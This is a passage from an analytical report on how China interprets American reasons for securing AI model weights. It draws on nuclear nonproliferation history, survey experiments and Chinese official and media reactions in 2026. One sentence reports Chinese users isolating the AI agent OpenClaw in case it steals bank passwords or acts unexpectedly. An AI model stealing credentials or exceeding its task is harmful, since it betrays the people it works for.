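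*The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* attributes the wider change in China's policy that decade to Beijing's concern about the spread of weapons and about its image, its wish for stable relations with Washington, and American efforts to influence its behaviour. It also predicted that future progress would depend on how the two governments handled missile defence and Taiwan. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros note that from 1992 onwards China signed three major treaties that it had harshly criticised for years, and then built a legal system of export controls.

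China seems to have joined the nonproliferation regime mainly to gain international standing, while a shared interest in preventing proliferation seems to better explain the export controls that followed. If so, China began following the rules before it was fully convinced of their purpose. If Washington wants similar cooperation on AI, it might get further by offering China a respected role in making the rules than by trying to prove that its own motives are pure.

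### Terrorists, smugglers and ships

Two measures from 2003 and 2004 come closer to guarding weights against terrorists, because both cover non-state actors. The first was the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which the United States and ten partners agreed to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, related materials and missiles. Its principles apply to states as well as non-state actors. China declined to join. Chinese officials said they shared the aim but worried that participants would go beyond international law when they stopped ships.

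The second was UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which China voted for in April 2004. It requires every government not to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw attempts by those actors to get them, and to secure sensitive materials and control their export.

In March 2016 China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre in Beijing. It trains people to guard and track nuclear material and to detect smuggling. Hu Jintao, then China's president, had promised such a centre at a summit in Washington in 2010. China paid for the buildings and the United States supplied equipment.

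| Measure | Main target | Who made the rules | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | For Kennedy, chiefly China | United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Rejected it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons | Mainly the two superpowers, through a UN that excluded Beijing | Rejected it, then joined in 1992 |
| PSI, 2003 | States and non-state actors | United States and ten partners | Declined to join |
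| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Non-state actors | Security Council, where China has a veto | Voted for it |
| Beijing centre, 2016 | Thieves, smugglers and insiders | China and the United States together | Helped to build it |

In the table, China appears to accept measures against non-state actors and refuse measures against states. But it also had a veto or an equal say in both of the measures it accepted from the start, so these cases can't show whether it accepted them because of whom they targeted or because of its say in the forum.

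While the Security Council was negotiating Resolution 1540, China objected to an explicit reference to interdiction, meaning the stopping and searching of shipments, and the United States removed it. China refused to endorse interdiction even though the resolution targeted non-state actors and was negotiated in a forum China likes. In 2009, China voted for Resolution 1874, although it targeted the government of North Korea, a Chinese ally. That resolution called on states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo, including on the high seas if the country whose flag the ship flew agreed.

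China therefore probably objected less to the PSI's targets than to who could decide to board a ship. In 1993 the United States had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and shadowed it for weeks. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. An official who remembered the incident could want to stop terrorists and still not trust Washington to choose which ships to search.

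When nonproliferation rules go through the UN Security Council, China can use its veto to limit how other countries use them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that it supports the United Nations playing "its due role" in nonproliferation. China also loses little by voting to keep weapons from gangs, because it has a veto and a recognised arsenal, neither of which Mao's government had in 1963.

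Accusations of theft can end even narrow cooperation. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear material. The exchange collapsed at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Any exchange of advice on securing model weights would start amid similar accusations.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

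The nuclear treaties depended on other countries agreeing to give something up, whereas an American company can secure its servers without China's agreement. A closer nuclear equivalent would be a fence around an American warhead store, which *People's Daily* did not object to in 1968. China's nuclear record is therefore a better guide to how Beijing would view chip tracking, export controls or a global ban on publishing dangerous models than to how it would view weight security alone.

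Weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original untouched. American intelligence struggled even with large factories. In August 1964 the CIA had satellite photographs of China's test site but wrongly judged that a test would not come until after the end of the year. It expected a plutonium bomb and did not realize that a uranium plant it had known about since 1959 was already producing the material for a bomb. A treaty on weights would have to verify something much smaller and easier to hide. Chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to fissile material, would be easier to count.

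Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies hold the weights of leading AI models. The American proposals for a new Manhattan Project would narrow this difference, though for now any agreement would have to bind firms that compete with each other at home. Resolution 1540 is the better precedent because it makes governments responsible for what people in their territory do. However, it rests on the assumption that no government wants to give dangerous materials away, whereas several Chinese companies publish their weights to win users.

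China's position in AI also differs from its nuclear position in either period. It had no bomb in 1963 and a recognised arsenal by 1992, but in AI it is now a few months behind the United States by most estimates. Beijing might reason, as it did in 1992, that a country which already has powerful models gains by keeping them from others. It might also reason, as it did in 1963, that any rule agreed now would lock in the current ranking, with America on top.

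The second way of thinking may be harder to overcome with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Mao believed that even a few bombs would raise China's standing, and a small arsenal that survives an attack can deter a much larger one, so a country could accept having fewer weapons. If AI keeps improving quickly, there may be no comparable point at which second place is good enough, and Beijing would have more reason to ask whether a nonproliferation rule was also meant to keep China behind.

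## Survey experiments on how Chinese and American publics read each other

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a slightly different story or question, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the wording. Political scientists have used this method to test how people in China and the United States interpret each other's motives, though mostly with stories about warships, islands and trade.

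### How each public explains military moves

In 2016 Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States, published as *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). Respondents considered one confrontation in the South China Sea and another around Hawaii. In both countries, people thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively, as security dilemma theory predicts. But *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reports that Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

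The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's point of view before choosing a response, which scholars often recommend as a cure for mistrust. This made Americans more willing to answer a Chinese step back with one of their own. But it made Chinese respondents, who took an American step back as a sign of weakness, more inclined to escalate.

Chinese listeners face much the same exercise when an American official explains why a company is guarding its weights. Those who already believe that the United States wants to hold China down may infer that motive even from a statement about terrorists.

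*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of data from both countries, reports that perspective-taking reduces the wish to escalate and that nationalism is a more consistent predictor of hawkish views. But an average across the two countries could hide an increase in one of them, so the separate results are a better guide to Chinese opinion.

The American results may be out of date. In Pew Research Center polls that Abbe cites, the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Opinion has since softened a little. In 2026, 27% viewed China favourably, up from 14% in 2023, but 71% still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suspects that Americans would now respond more like the Chinese participants did in 2016.

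### Whether reassurance lowers suspicion

In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), Mark Bell and Kai Quek tried more directly to reduce mistrust. They surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted them to consider four things that theorists expect to make rivals less afraid: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

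The prompt about defensive weapons is the most relevant to model weights, because securing them is also defensive. If the distinction between defensive and offensive does not reassure Chinese respondents about weapons, it may not reassure them about data centres. But a survey prompt is weak reassurance compared with a government explaining a policy for months and acting accordingly.

In a smaller study recounted by Abbe, students in China's Zhejiang province played a game in which they decided how much money to send to a partner. Students who considered their partner's point of view sent more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Talk of preserving a lead presents AI as a competition, so it might make Chinese listeners less generous even when they learn nothing new from it about American aims. However, the stakes in the study were small, and the students were not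 dealing with foreigners.

Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, compared how a rising power's statements and actions affect American views of it. They surveyed 813 people at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the US public. Everyone read about an unnamed, undemocratic country that was growing fast and would be much more powerful in 25 years. In one version, its foreign aid followed international best practice and helped ordinary people, while in another it mostly helped local elites. Powers and Strange separately varied whether the country's leaders said they were satisfied with their influence in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Respondents then said whether the country threatened American security, whether it would try to change international rules in ways that hurt the United States, and whether it should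 have more influence.

Good conduct generally reassured both groups more than satisfied speeches did. But when the country was already behaving well, satisfied speeches made it seem substantially less threatening. This fits the theory that cheap talk reveals little by itself, and suggests that words reassure more when they match a government's actions. Nonproliferation language would then reassure China most if Washington also restricted dangerous American open-weight models.

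This result may not apply to Beijing, because the respondents were Americans judging a rising power, whereas Beijing is judging the country that is already ahead. The "speeches" treatment also described whether the country had demanded more power in those institutions, which is partly an action, so Powers and Strange may have overestimated the effect of words alone.

Even costly signals may reassure less than theory suggests. *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong page summarizing Quek's research, describes three experiments from 2016 on how people signal determination. More determined players were more likely to send costly signals, as the theory predicts, but the people watching did not back down, though the players had expected them to. In later experiments, Quek found that signals became more credible when the costs were high. These experiments concerned threats rather than reassurance,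 but if senders also overestimate the effect of reassuring signals, Washington will expect more credit for a concession than Beijing gives it.

### What makes restraint acceptable to the Chinese public

American statements may also affect what Chinese leaders can defend at home. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, surveyed people in China in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader makes concessions. They varied how the leader backed down and compared approval with a baseline in which the leader simply conceded. The third column of the table infers from their results what might apply to an AI agreement.

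| How the leader handled the concession | Approval compared with the baseline | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | Retaliating against chip controls with trade measures while still joining safety talks |
| Appealed to China's peaceful identity | Higher | Presenting limits on dangerous models as a Chinese contribution to world safety |
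| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher | Warning what an AI-assisted attack could do to the Chinese economy |
| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher | Negotiating the rules through the UN |
| Backed down after US military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | Accepting American terms under open pressure |

A government that wants Chinese cooperation should therefore care about the reason it gives, even if Beijing does not believe it. Chinese leaders can tell their public that they are helping to protect the world if Washington says it wants to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but the same agreement looks like surrender if Washington says it wants to stay ahead of China. The result also counts against using public threats to get a deal, although private threats might not have the same effect.

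Boasting about an agreement afterwards could do similar damage. During the US-China trade war, Quek and John Koo tested ways for the Chinese government to present backing down as a win. According to HKU's summary, some of these reduced public disapproval of backing down, but they could lose their effect when the United States used the same language about itself, even if the United States was the one that had backed down. An American president who celebrated an AI agreement as a victory could make it harder for Chinese leaders to keep their side of it.

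Chinese leaders also create some of this pressure themselves. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses two survey experiments and a natural comparison to study what happens when leaders denounce foreign provocations. It finds that these leaders face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough, whether the provocation is real, remembered or exaggerated. If an American senator brags about beating China, Beijing can limit the damage by ignoring the remark rather than repeating it on national television, which would make it harder for officials to cooperate later.

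*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two experiments in which Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but approved of vague threats that the government did not act on. An official in Beijing can therefore condemn American AI policy in general terms without committing the government to much.

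Public opinion probably doesn't prevent Chinese leaders from cooperating if they want to. In national survey experiments, Quek and Samuel Chan tested the arguments the government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about the rival did not change. Highly patriotic citizens were harder to persuade, unless they noticed that the government was trying to persuade them.

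### Surveys on AI

Recent surveys on AI have mostly asked about regulation and military use. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares public preferences for different kinds of AI regulation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

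Respondents were choosing where AI rules in general should come from, so their answers do not rule out support for cooperation against terrorists. Someone who wants Beijing to regulate Chinese chatbots could still support an agreement on biological weapons. The survey also did not ask Chinese respondents what they thought America was trying to achieve.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Ipsos asked about support for military uses of AI and trust in the major powers. Pollsters can therefore ask people in China fairly sensitive questions about AI, although this survey was not about reasons for guarding a model.

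### From survey answers to decisions in Beijing

Ordinary citizens do not decide how China responds to American AI policy. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that the two groups differ less in how they make decisions than political scientists tend to assume. That is some reason to think the public can stand in for officials, but nobody has run these experiments on China's top leaders. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss drew on five surveys of Chinese attitudes and found that the public was more hawkish than dovish, and that elites and frequent internet users were more hawkish still.

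Leaders also discuss their decisions with others. In a large experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. A committee of senior officials might therefore be harder to reassure than a person answering a survey alone.

Chinese respondents may also give guarded answers, because they cannot be sure who will read them. The comparison between groups is still valid if everyone hides the same amount of sympathy for the United States, but not if one version of the story makes the patriotic answer more obvious. A story in which Americans boast about beating China might do that, and researchers could mistake caution for anger.

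Americans can be guarded too. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. About a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure, and some described "hawkflation" in Washington's discussion of China. Chinese readers of an American speech about winning the AI race therefore have to guess how much of it reflects policy rather than the speaker's career concerns.

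Kertzer and colleagues found that it makes little difference whether a scenario is hypothetical, although adding detail weakens the effects. The subject matter is still a problem, because weight security is slow, technical and mostly invisible, which makes it harder to picture than a sudden clash between warships. Many respondents will have no opinion about model weights before the survey, so one sentence about American motives could sway them much more than it would sway an official who has followed the issue for years.

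### A direct test of the two framings

No published experiment seems to have tested how Chinese respondents react to the two reasons for guarding weights. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. All respondents would read that a leading American AI company had cut the number of staff with access to its weights and begun vetting those who still had it. One group would read no reason for the change, a second would read that US officials wanted to keep the model from terrorists, and a third would read that US officials wanted to stay ahead of China. Half of each group would also read that Washington had invited Chinese inspectors to check the security rules.

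Respondents would then say what they thought the United States wanted, whether China should speed up its own AI work, and whether it should join talks on keeping models from terrorists. With about 1,000 people assigned to each reason, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of six percentage points. They could reduce guarded answers by showing people a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with. Half the lists would include an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count between the two groups would estimate the share of people who agreed with it. A version for American respondents could describe a Chinese company. A smaller survey of Chinese policy scholars would come closer to the views of the people who advise Beijing.

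If people who read about terrorists answered like those given no reason, while people who read about staying ahead were more hostile, Washington would gain more by avoiding boasts than by offering reassurance. If all three groups answered alike but the invitation to inspectors reduced suspicion, American officials could worry less about their wording and more about what they would let China see.

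## Chinese reactions to lead-preservation statements

Without an experiment, the best evidence of how people in China interpret American reasons for guarding AI is their published replies. The sources of these replies differ greatly in standing. The foreign ministry takes reporters' questions at regular briefings. The commerce ministry handles trade disputes and can back its statements with trade measures. *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, has a reputation for combative nationalism. The academics it quotes speak for themselves, but its editors choose which ones to quote.

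### The texts of 2024 and the "AI duel"

Neither ministry seems to have replied publicly to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or to the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The silence about the essay is unsurprising, since Aschenbrenner held no office. Beijing may have ignored the Commission because it expected that an advisory body's proposal would not be adopted, or it may have taken the proposal seriously and seen no advantage in saying so.

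An expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under China's industry ministry, replied to the Commission in Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance*. The headline gives the expected view of American motives, but the expert also argued that the original Manhattan Project succeeded because the United States could mobilise the best scientists, engineers and resources. The expert concluded that a government facing a major technological challenge needs to bring together people, materials and money. A Chinese official who agreed could have taken the American proposal as an argument for a Chinese one. A single opinion piece can't show that any official did, but critics of an announced race were worried about this reaction.

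Other Chinese writers had little respect for the Commission. In a later Global Times article, *Beware a New Technological Cold War*, Zhang Jiadong wrote that it had long been keen to stir up trouble between the two countries. Zhang argued that withholding technology backfires, and wrote that Britain's strict guarding of its industrial methods during the Industrial Revolution slowed American industry for a while but also pushed Americans to become self-reliant. The example only partly supports the argument, because Americans also got British methods from emigrants such as Samuel Slater, who memorised the workings of English cotton mills before he left. Tighter security might have slowed American industry for longer.

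By May 2025, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, had published an article that appeared in English as *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025). CICIR's researchers thought that Washington was spreading American AI around the world while trying to suppress China's influence and steer other countries away from Chinese AI. A think tank article is not government policy, but officials in Beijing could have read this interpretation 16 months before Amodei's essay on slowing down.

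The reaction to an American energy plan shows how a stated purpose can affect the way Chinese commentators read a policy. In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would quadruple American nuclear power capacity over 25 years, and an American politician said this would produce enough electricity to win the "AI duel" with China. Global Times asked Wang Yong, Xiao Qian and Lin Boqiang to discuss the phrase. Wang, a professor at Peking University, accepted that the plan also served American manufacturing and energy security, but thought the word "duel" revealed the geopolitical calculation behind it.

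Neither a nuclear power station in Ohio nor a lock on a data centre takes anything from China, and nobody in Beijing would normally regard American power stations as a hostile act. But after an American politician described them as weapons in a duel, the Chinese scholar Wang took the description as evidence about the whole policy, as Trager's account of hostile statements predicts. However, Wang did not propose any response to the wording, and the newspaper, not Wang, had chosen it as the subject of the discussion.

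### Distillation and the advisory of September 8

By the summer of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were arguing mostly about distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) traces the dispute to complaints by American AI companies early in the year. Starting in April, the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, both houses of Congress worked on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint effort to counter the practice.

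Some Americans went further and attributed China's progress in AI largely to buying and stealing. The House Select Committee on China called its report on the subject *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. Xiao Qian, who studies AI and security at Tsinghua University, responded calmly in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026). Xiao wrote that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", were leading Washington to see the competition as a matter of national security more than of innovation. Xiao treated American fear as something China had to deal with, without conceding that it was justified.

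In July senior American officials threatened investigations and sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In the Chinese commerce ministry's *Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, a spokesperson accused Washington of turning technology into a political tool and punishing Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the text as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, calls the statement the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation about Kimi K3. CSET notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

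The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA then issued their joint advisory on September 8. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, the agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The developers allegedly sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for Global Times that the agencies were concerned that distillation was helping Chinese models to keep closing the gap, and that it could strengthen military and hacking abilities that China might use against the United States and its allies. Both concerns are about China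 as a state rather than about terrorists.

Both Chinese ministries replied the next day. At the foreign ministry's briefing, spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She hoped Washington would carry out what the two presidents had agreed and stop making unfounded accusations. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together more. The published accounts of her answer contain no threat and no claim about what Washington wanted.

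In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the advisory further evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power" and suppressing competition. It said Washington's aim was to ensure that only the United States could win. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies have disclosed in their own research reports that they distil Chinese models extensively. It said that by having its security agencies issue the advisory, Washington was using state power to protect the profits of a few companies. It also complained that American AI companies wrote unfair terms into their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions, and suspected that the advisory was meant to lend those terms official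 support.

The ministry ended by threatening that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington acted to contain Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". But it also said China was willing to hold constructive and professional discussions with the United States through the dialogue on AI that the two presidents had agreed to start.

The ministry threatened to retaliate for sanctions or similar action, not for accusations alone. It named no countermeasure, so the threat committed Beijing to little. The two ministries may have sounded so different because they do different jobs. The commerce ministry would have to respond to any sanctions, while the foreign ministry was preparing for Xi Jinping's meeting with President Trump on September 24. The difference in tone does not show that one reply was Beijing's real opinion and the other a performance.

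The commerce ministry's reply is also a poor guide to what it would say about weight security, because its defence rests entirely on distillation being normal business. It complained that Washington was "smearing a common industry practice as an attack", which assumes that an attack is something different. No Chinese official is likely to argue that breaking into a company's servers and copying its files is common industry practice. If Americans accused China of stealing weights, the ministry would probably deny it, but it would need a different argument for calling the countermeasures unfair.

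American speeches about winning gave Chinese writers material, as Kennedy's speech on the test ban had in 1963. Chen and Li first quoted Liu Wei, an engineer at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who said that Washington wanted to preserve its lead in frontier AI. They then quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had said in remarks published on the day of the advisory that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". They presented this as a sign of growing American anxiety. Liu had reached his view independently, but Bessent's words made it easier for readers to believe.

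### The foreign ministry's answer to Amodei

Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier four days after the advisory, and he was much franker about wanting to stay ahead. He believed his proposed measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

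On September 14 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied in two sentences, which Wu and Cao (2026) quoted in a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua. He said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He added that spreading various "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and would serve nobody's interests. He did not mention chips, distillation or model weights.

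Xinhua's English reports made Guo's point harder to follow by translating "threat narratives" as "fear-mongering". That afternoon, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) said that Guo was responding to company leaders who wanted to slow AI down. An English reader could easily have concluded that China was dismissing the dangers of AI. Six hours later, a second version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), added Amodei's claim about the risk from a Chinese advantage. Guo was probably objecting mainly to Americans who portray China as a threat, since the question was partly about that, but his words could also cover warnings about AI.

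Some English-language coverage attributed much stronger words to the Chinese government. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had described the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry can't have been talking about the essay, because it made that remark on September 9, in answer to a question about the advisory, and Amodei published on September 12. The Global Times report on the essay, which Stan cited, mentions the ministry's remark but places it "just days before" Amodei's article.

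The phrase "Cold War script" in Stan's headline came from a Global Times commentary, which the article also mentions. It did not come from the government either. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributed the phrase correctly and translated it as "Cold War playbook".

A remark Mao Ning made on September 11 could similarly be mistaken for a response to Amodei's essay, because the Chinese news site Guancha quoted it in its article on the essay. Mao said that China firmly opposed distorting the facts to attack and smear it. She said this the day before the essay appeared, apparently in answer to a question about an Anthropic report on alleged China-linked activities.

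With these corrections, Beijing's response to the essay looks surprisingly mild. It had answered three American security agencies with a long attack and a threat, but it gave only two general sentences to Amodei, an executive who openly wanted a longer American lead. One might expect the opposite if Beijing cared mainly about stated purposes. The comparison suggests that Beijing pays more attention to what the American government does than to what prominent Americans say. But the response may also have been mild because Amodei holds no office and cannot impose sanctions, because the commerce ministry had just made its views on hegemony clear, or because Xi was about to meet Trump.

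### Hu Xijin's cage

The harsher replies to Amodei came from newspapers and commentators. On September 13 the Chinese edition of Global Times published the commentary about a Cold War script, which Beijing Daily reposted. It accepted that rapid progress in AI had created real dangers for all of humanity, including loss of control. But it said that Amodei wanted to choke off China's progress, widen the gap, and only then negotiate with China about a joint slowdown. It listed his three restrictions as a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and measures to stop anyone stealing or leaking the core weights of large models.

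The newspaper compared his plan to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains that excludes China. It argued that China had become too large a supplier of AI for anyone to exclude, and that trying to exclude it would make a loss of control more likely. It did not explain why preventing the theft of American weights belonged on a list of measures against China.

Hu Xijin, who used to edit Global Times and is one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, made a similar list the next day. He published his essay, whose title means roughly *Amodei wants to turn a frontier slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI* (2026), on the website of the broadcaster Phoenix, in a section for user-submitted articles. Hu rarely strays far from the official line, but he was not speaking for the government.

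Hu was replying partly to people in Chinese technology circles who had accepted Amodei's argument that a slowdown would protect humanity. He said he respected them and believed Amodei really did want to reduce the danger. Hu took the danger seriously too, saying that almost everyone he knew who used the AI agent OpenClaw, or planned to, kept it on a separate computer so that it couldn't steal their bank passwords or do something unexpected. But he thought Amodei was also using the slowdown to build a cage around Chinese AI, and had been entirely open about it. As evidence, he cited Amodei's calls for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and stronger security at AI companies to stop hackers stealing weights.

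Hu's article is probably the most direct evidence of how a Chinese commentator interprets weight security when an American presents it as a way to stay ahead. Hu treated securing Anthropic's servers as one of several measures to contain China, even though it restricts only those Chinese companies that intend to break in.

Hu may have mentioned weight security because he was going through Amodei's list. That is a simpler explanation than the one an American hawk might give, that Hu had accidentally admitted China depends on stealing models. Guancha, citing Reuters, also reported that Amodei wanted tighter restrictions on chips, distillation and weights so that China could not close the gap. Amodei had listed weight security, a defensive measure, with two measures meant to hold China back, and had given the same reason for all three. If he had presented weight security as part of his first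 step, in which companies prove to outside evaluators that they are operating safely, Hu might not have mentioned it. This is an inference, but it would also explain why neither Hu nor Global Times described any harm weight security would do to China.

Hu accepted that Amodei's concern for safety was sincere, but still ended by urging his readers never to relax their guard against him. He thought Amodei was trying both to reduce the risk of losing control of AI and to hold back a competitor. As in Glaser's account of states with mixed motives, proof of a good motive did not rule out a hostile one. Hu's reaction suggests that believing Americans' concern for safety is sincere may not make China less suspicious, although many Americans assume it would.

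Hu argued more broadly that geopolitics still shapes AI far more than AI shapes geopolitics, so the first question about any slowdown is how Washington might use it. He described American AI as a huge head on an underdeveloped body. He thought American companies needed China to slow down as much as they needed to slow down themselves, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind, cost far less, and had spread through ordinary businesses. In Hu's view, Amodei could not bring that about alone and had to persuade Washington to do it. This explanation is as much commercial as strategic, and it would apply to almost any proposal from Anthropic that disadvantaged its Chinese competitors.

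### Scholars and other commentators

Experts quoted in Global Times' English report on the essay often pointed to commercial motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out. Xiao Qian said that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his advantage. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over China.

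Xiao had sounded more conciliatory less than two weeks earlier in an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) republished in Chinese as *China and the United States Should Jointly Advance AI Safety* (2026). Xiao called for quick action and clear goals in the coming talks between the two governments, and was encouraged that leading AI developers in both countries had begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI. Someone can think that Amodei is protecting his business and still want the two governments to talk. But Global Times readers would have seen only Xiao's criticism, while *Foreign Policy* readers would have seen mainly the case for cooperation.

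CISS had taken a similar line in June in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection that includes essays by Xiao and Sun Chenghao. Its introduction urged China and the United States to work together on developing and governing AI. The collection came out three months before Amodei's essay, so it is evidence of what these scholars already wanted, not of how they reacted to him.

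Two days after Hu's article, Global Times asked several experts about the American argument over slowing AI development. Amodei wanted to slow it for safety, while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported that the experts saw the same aim behind both positions. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies were calling for a slowdown because they were finding it harder to stay ahead, and that none would actually slow down. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, said Americans expect other countries to treat the United States as it would treat them.

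These replies are not a fair test of how Chinese experts would respond to a safety argument. Amodei had tied his slowdown to preserving the American lead, so the experts did not have to look for a hidden motive. They might have been just as suspicious of a proposal that asked nothing of China, but we can't tell from these replies. If Chinese experts would see containment behind any reason an American gave, the choice of framing would hardly matter.

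In an article for a Chinese social media account, which the business site Huxiu republished on September 17, Li Yuhua compared the slowdown to the Hongmen banquet of 206 BC, when a warlord invited his rival to dinner and the warlord's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li expected Washington to invite China to slow down too, and to accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety if it refused. If China accepted, it might have to submit to model tests, monitoring of its computing power and outside verification, under international rules copied from American industry standards. Those rules could limit China's ability to catch up.

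This objection is more serious than a complaint about hypocrisy because it applies even if every American involved is sincere. It resembles the 1968 accusation in *People's Daily* that the leading countries were using the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep everyone else behind. American negotiators could answer it by letting China help write the tests, but not by wording their speeches more carefully.

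Some Chinese readers had been much friendlier to Amodei earlier in the year. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI that also harshly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised the essay faithfully the next day and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". He already supported chip controls then. Chinese technology media can therefore take his warnings about AI seriously even when they know he is critical of their government. However, AI Era writes for people interested in technology, which may explain why it was friendlier than Global Times.

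Distrust of Anthropic had also spread to people who build Chinese AI. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post Zhang translated, writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. On September 13 he wrote that AI would soon match him at his own job, but that he kept working because other companies would carry on if he stopped. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He had just helped release a new DeepSeek model, and the translated passages don't link his views to the previous day's essay. Still, his post gives Americans little reason to hope that talk of a longer lead will discourage Chinese engineers.

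### Where weight security fits

The replies of September 2026 are much clearer about chips and distillation than about weights.

| Measure in Amodei's essay | The two ministries | State media and commentators |
|---|---|---|
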